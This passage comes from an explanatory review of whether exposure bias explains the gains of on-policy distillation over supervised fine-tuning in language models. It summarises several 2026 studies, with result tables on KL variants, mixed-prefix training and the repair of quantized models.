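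With 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers and 1-billion-parameter students, the best average accuracy on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% with either text. Reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and worked better with the student's text. Zhao and colleagues used a form of reverse KL, which may be why the teacher's text did worse in their experiments. If so, their result is weaker evidence for exposure bias than it appears.

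The student's text did help on a harder version of the arithmetic task, where accuracy was 10% to 15% higher than with the teacher's text. Exposure bias could explain this, since a harder problem is more likely to lead the student to prefixes that the teacher's traces don't cover. But after further training with RLVR, the most accurate students were ones that had learned from the teacher's text.

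The traces in these experiments averaged only about 100 tokens, which left little room for errors to compound. Piskorz and colleagues also tried mathematics problems with solutions of about 600 tokens, where training on the student's text with reverse KL gave the best result. But they ran each condition only once and treat the result as suggestive.

In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) repeated four published comparisons of on-policy distillation with SFT. They chose the learning rate separately for each method and kept only successful teacher traces for SFT. The table shows the advantage of on-policy distillation over SFT in percentage points.

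| Original study | As published | In the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| TCOD | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| ReOPD | 6.0 | 0.1 |

Not all of the reduction came from better tuning. For TCOD, Xie and colleagues' first attempt at SFT already reached 65.7%, compared with the published 28.8%.

Their main experiments include a comparison that changes little besides the earlier part of the prefix. In multi-turn agent tasks, the earlier turns came either from recorded teacher runs or from the student's own run. In both versions, the student wrote the current response and learned from the teacher with the same loss. When the teacher and student were the same size, using the student's own history increased the share of the teacher's improvement that the student acquired by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points in four models. When an 8-billion-parameter teacher taught a 1.7-billion-parameter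 student, the share was 73.3% with the student's own history and 78.9% with the teacher's. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that on-policy text works less well when the two models differ greatly.

The effect was also small in a much stronger student. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on traces by gpt-oss-120b and then added a stage with mixed prefixes. They selected problems where the student's trace was more than 1.5 times as long as the teacher's, cut each student trace at a random point in its second half, and had the teacher write the rest. They then trained the student on the 12,700 results that passed their quality checks.

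| Stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | not given | 47.4% | 62.5% |
| After low-temperature teacher traces | 84.2% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| After high-temperature teacher traces | 87.7% | 83.0% | 67.6% |
| After mixed prefixes | 88.5% | 83.3% | 68.4% |

The mixed prefixes contributed 0.3 of the 35.9 points gained on AIME 2025. This may understate their value, because they were added last, when the remaining errors were probably the hardest to remove. But in a separate test on a weaker version of the student, adding 7,700 mixed-prefix traces raised accuracy by only 0.6 points on AIME 2025 and not at all on AIME 2024.

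Yan and colleagues cite another result as confirmation of exposure bias. The longer the teacher's trace for a problem, the more often the student's trace was over 1.5 times as long. But longer teacher traces usually come from harder problems, and a student might ramble on those regardless of its training prefixes.

The effect is much larger in heavily compressed models. Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, which slightly changes its probabilities at every step. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) quantized four small models to 2.79 or 1.88 bits per weight and first repaired them by distillation on fixed text. On average, the repaired models kept only 35% of their original accuracy on MATH-500. Further training on text they generated themselves raised this to 70%.

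The failures look like the drift expected from exposure bias. After the first repair, 70% of one model's MATH-500 answers ended in repeated phrases, compared with 12% before compression. On-policy training reduced that share to 17%.

Chen and colleagues also trained some of the models for an equal number of additional steps on the teacher's text, using the same problems. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

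| Model and bits per weight | After first repair | More teacher text | Student's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2.79 | 10.0% | 15.6% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 1.88 | 2.6% | 8.2% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2.79 | 20.6% | 23.2% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 1.88 | 8.4% | 15.8% | 24.2% |

Training on the student's own text did better than training on the teacher's in all 16 comparisons across these models and four benchmarks. Tripling the training on the teacher's text did not close the gap on school mathematics problems. In the table, between 53% and 90% of the gain from the on-policy stage could not be matched by training on more of the teacher's text.

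Those percentages are upper limits for the effect of the prefixes, because the on-policy stage also rewarded correct answers and used reverse KL instead of forward KL. The conditions were also unusually favourable. For all but the smallest model, the teacher was the student's own uncompressed version, so its predictions probably suited the student's text well. Exposure bias may therefore explain much of the damage from compression, but only a small part of what an uncompressed student gains from distillation.
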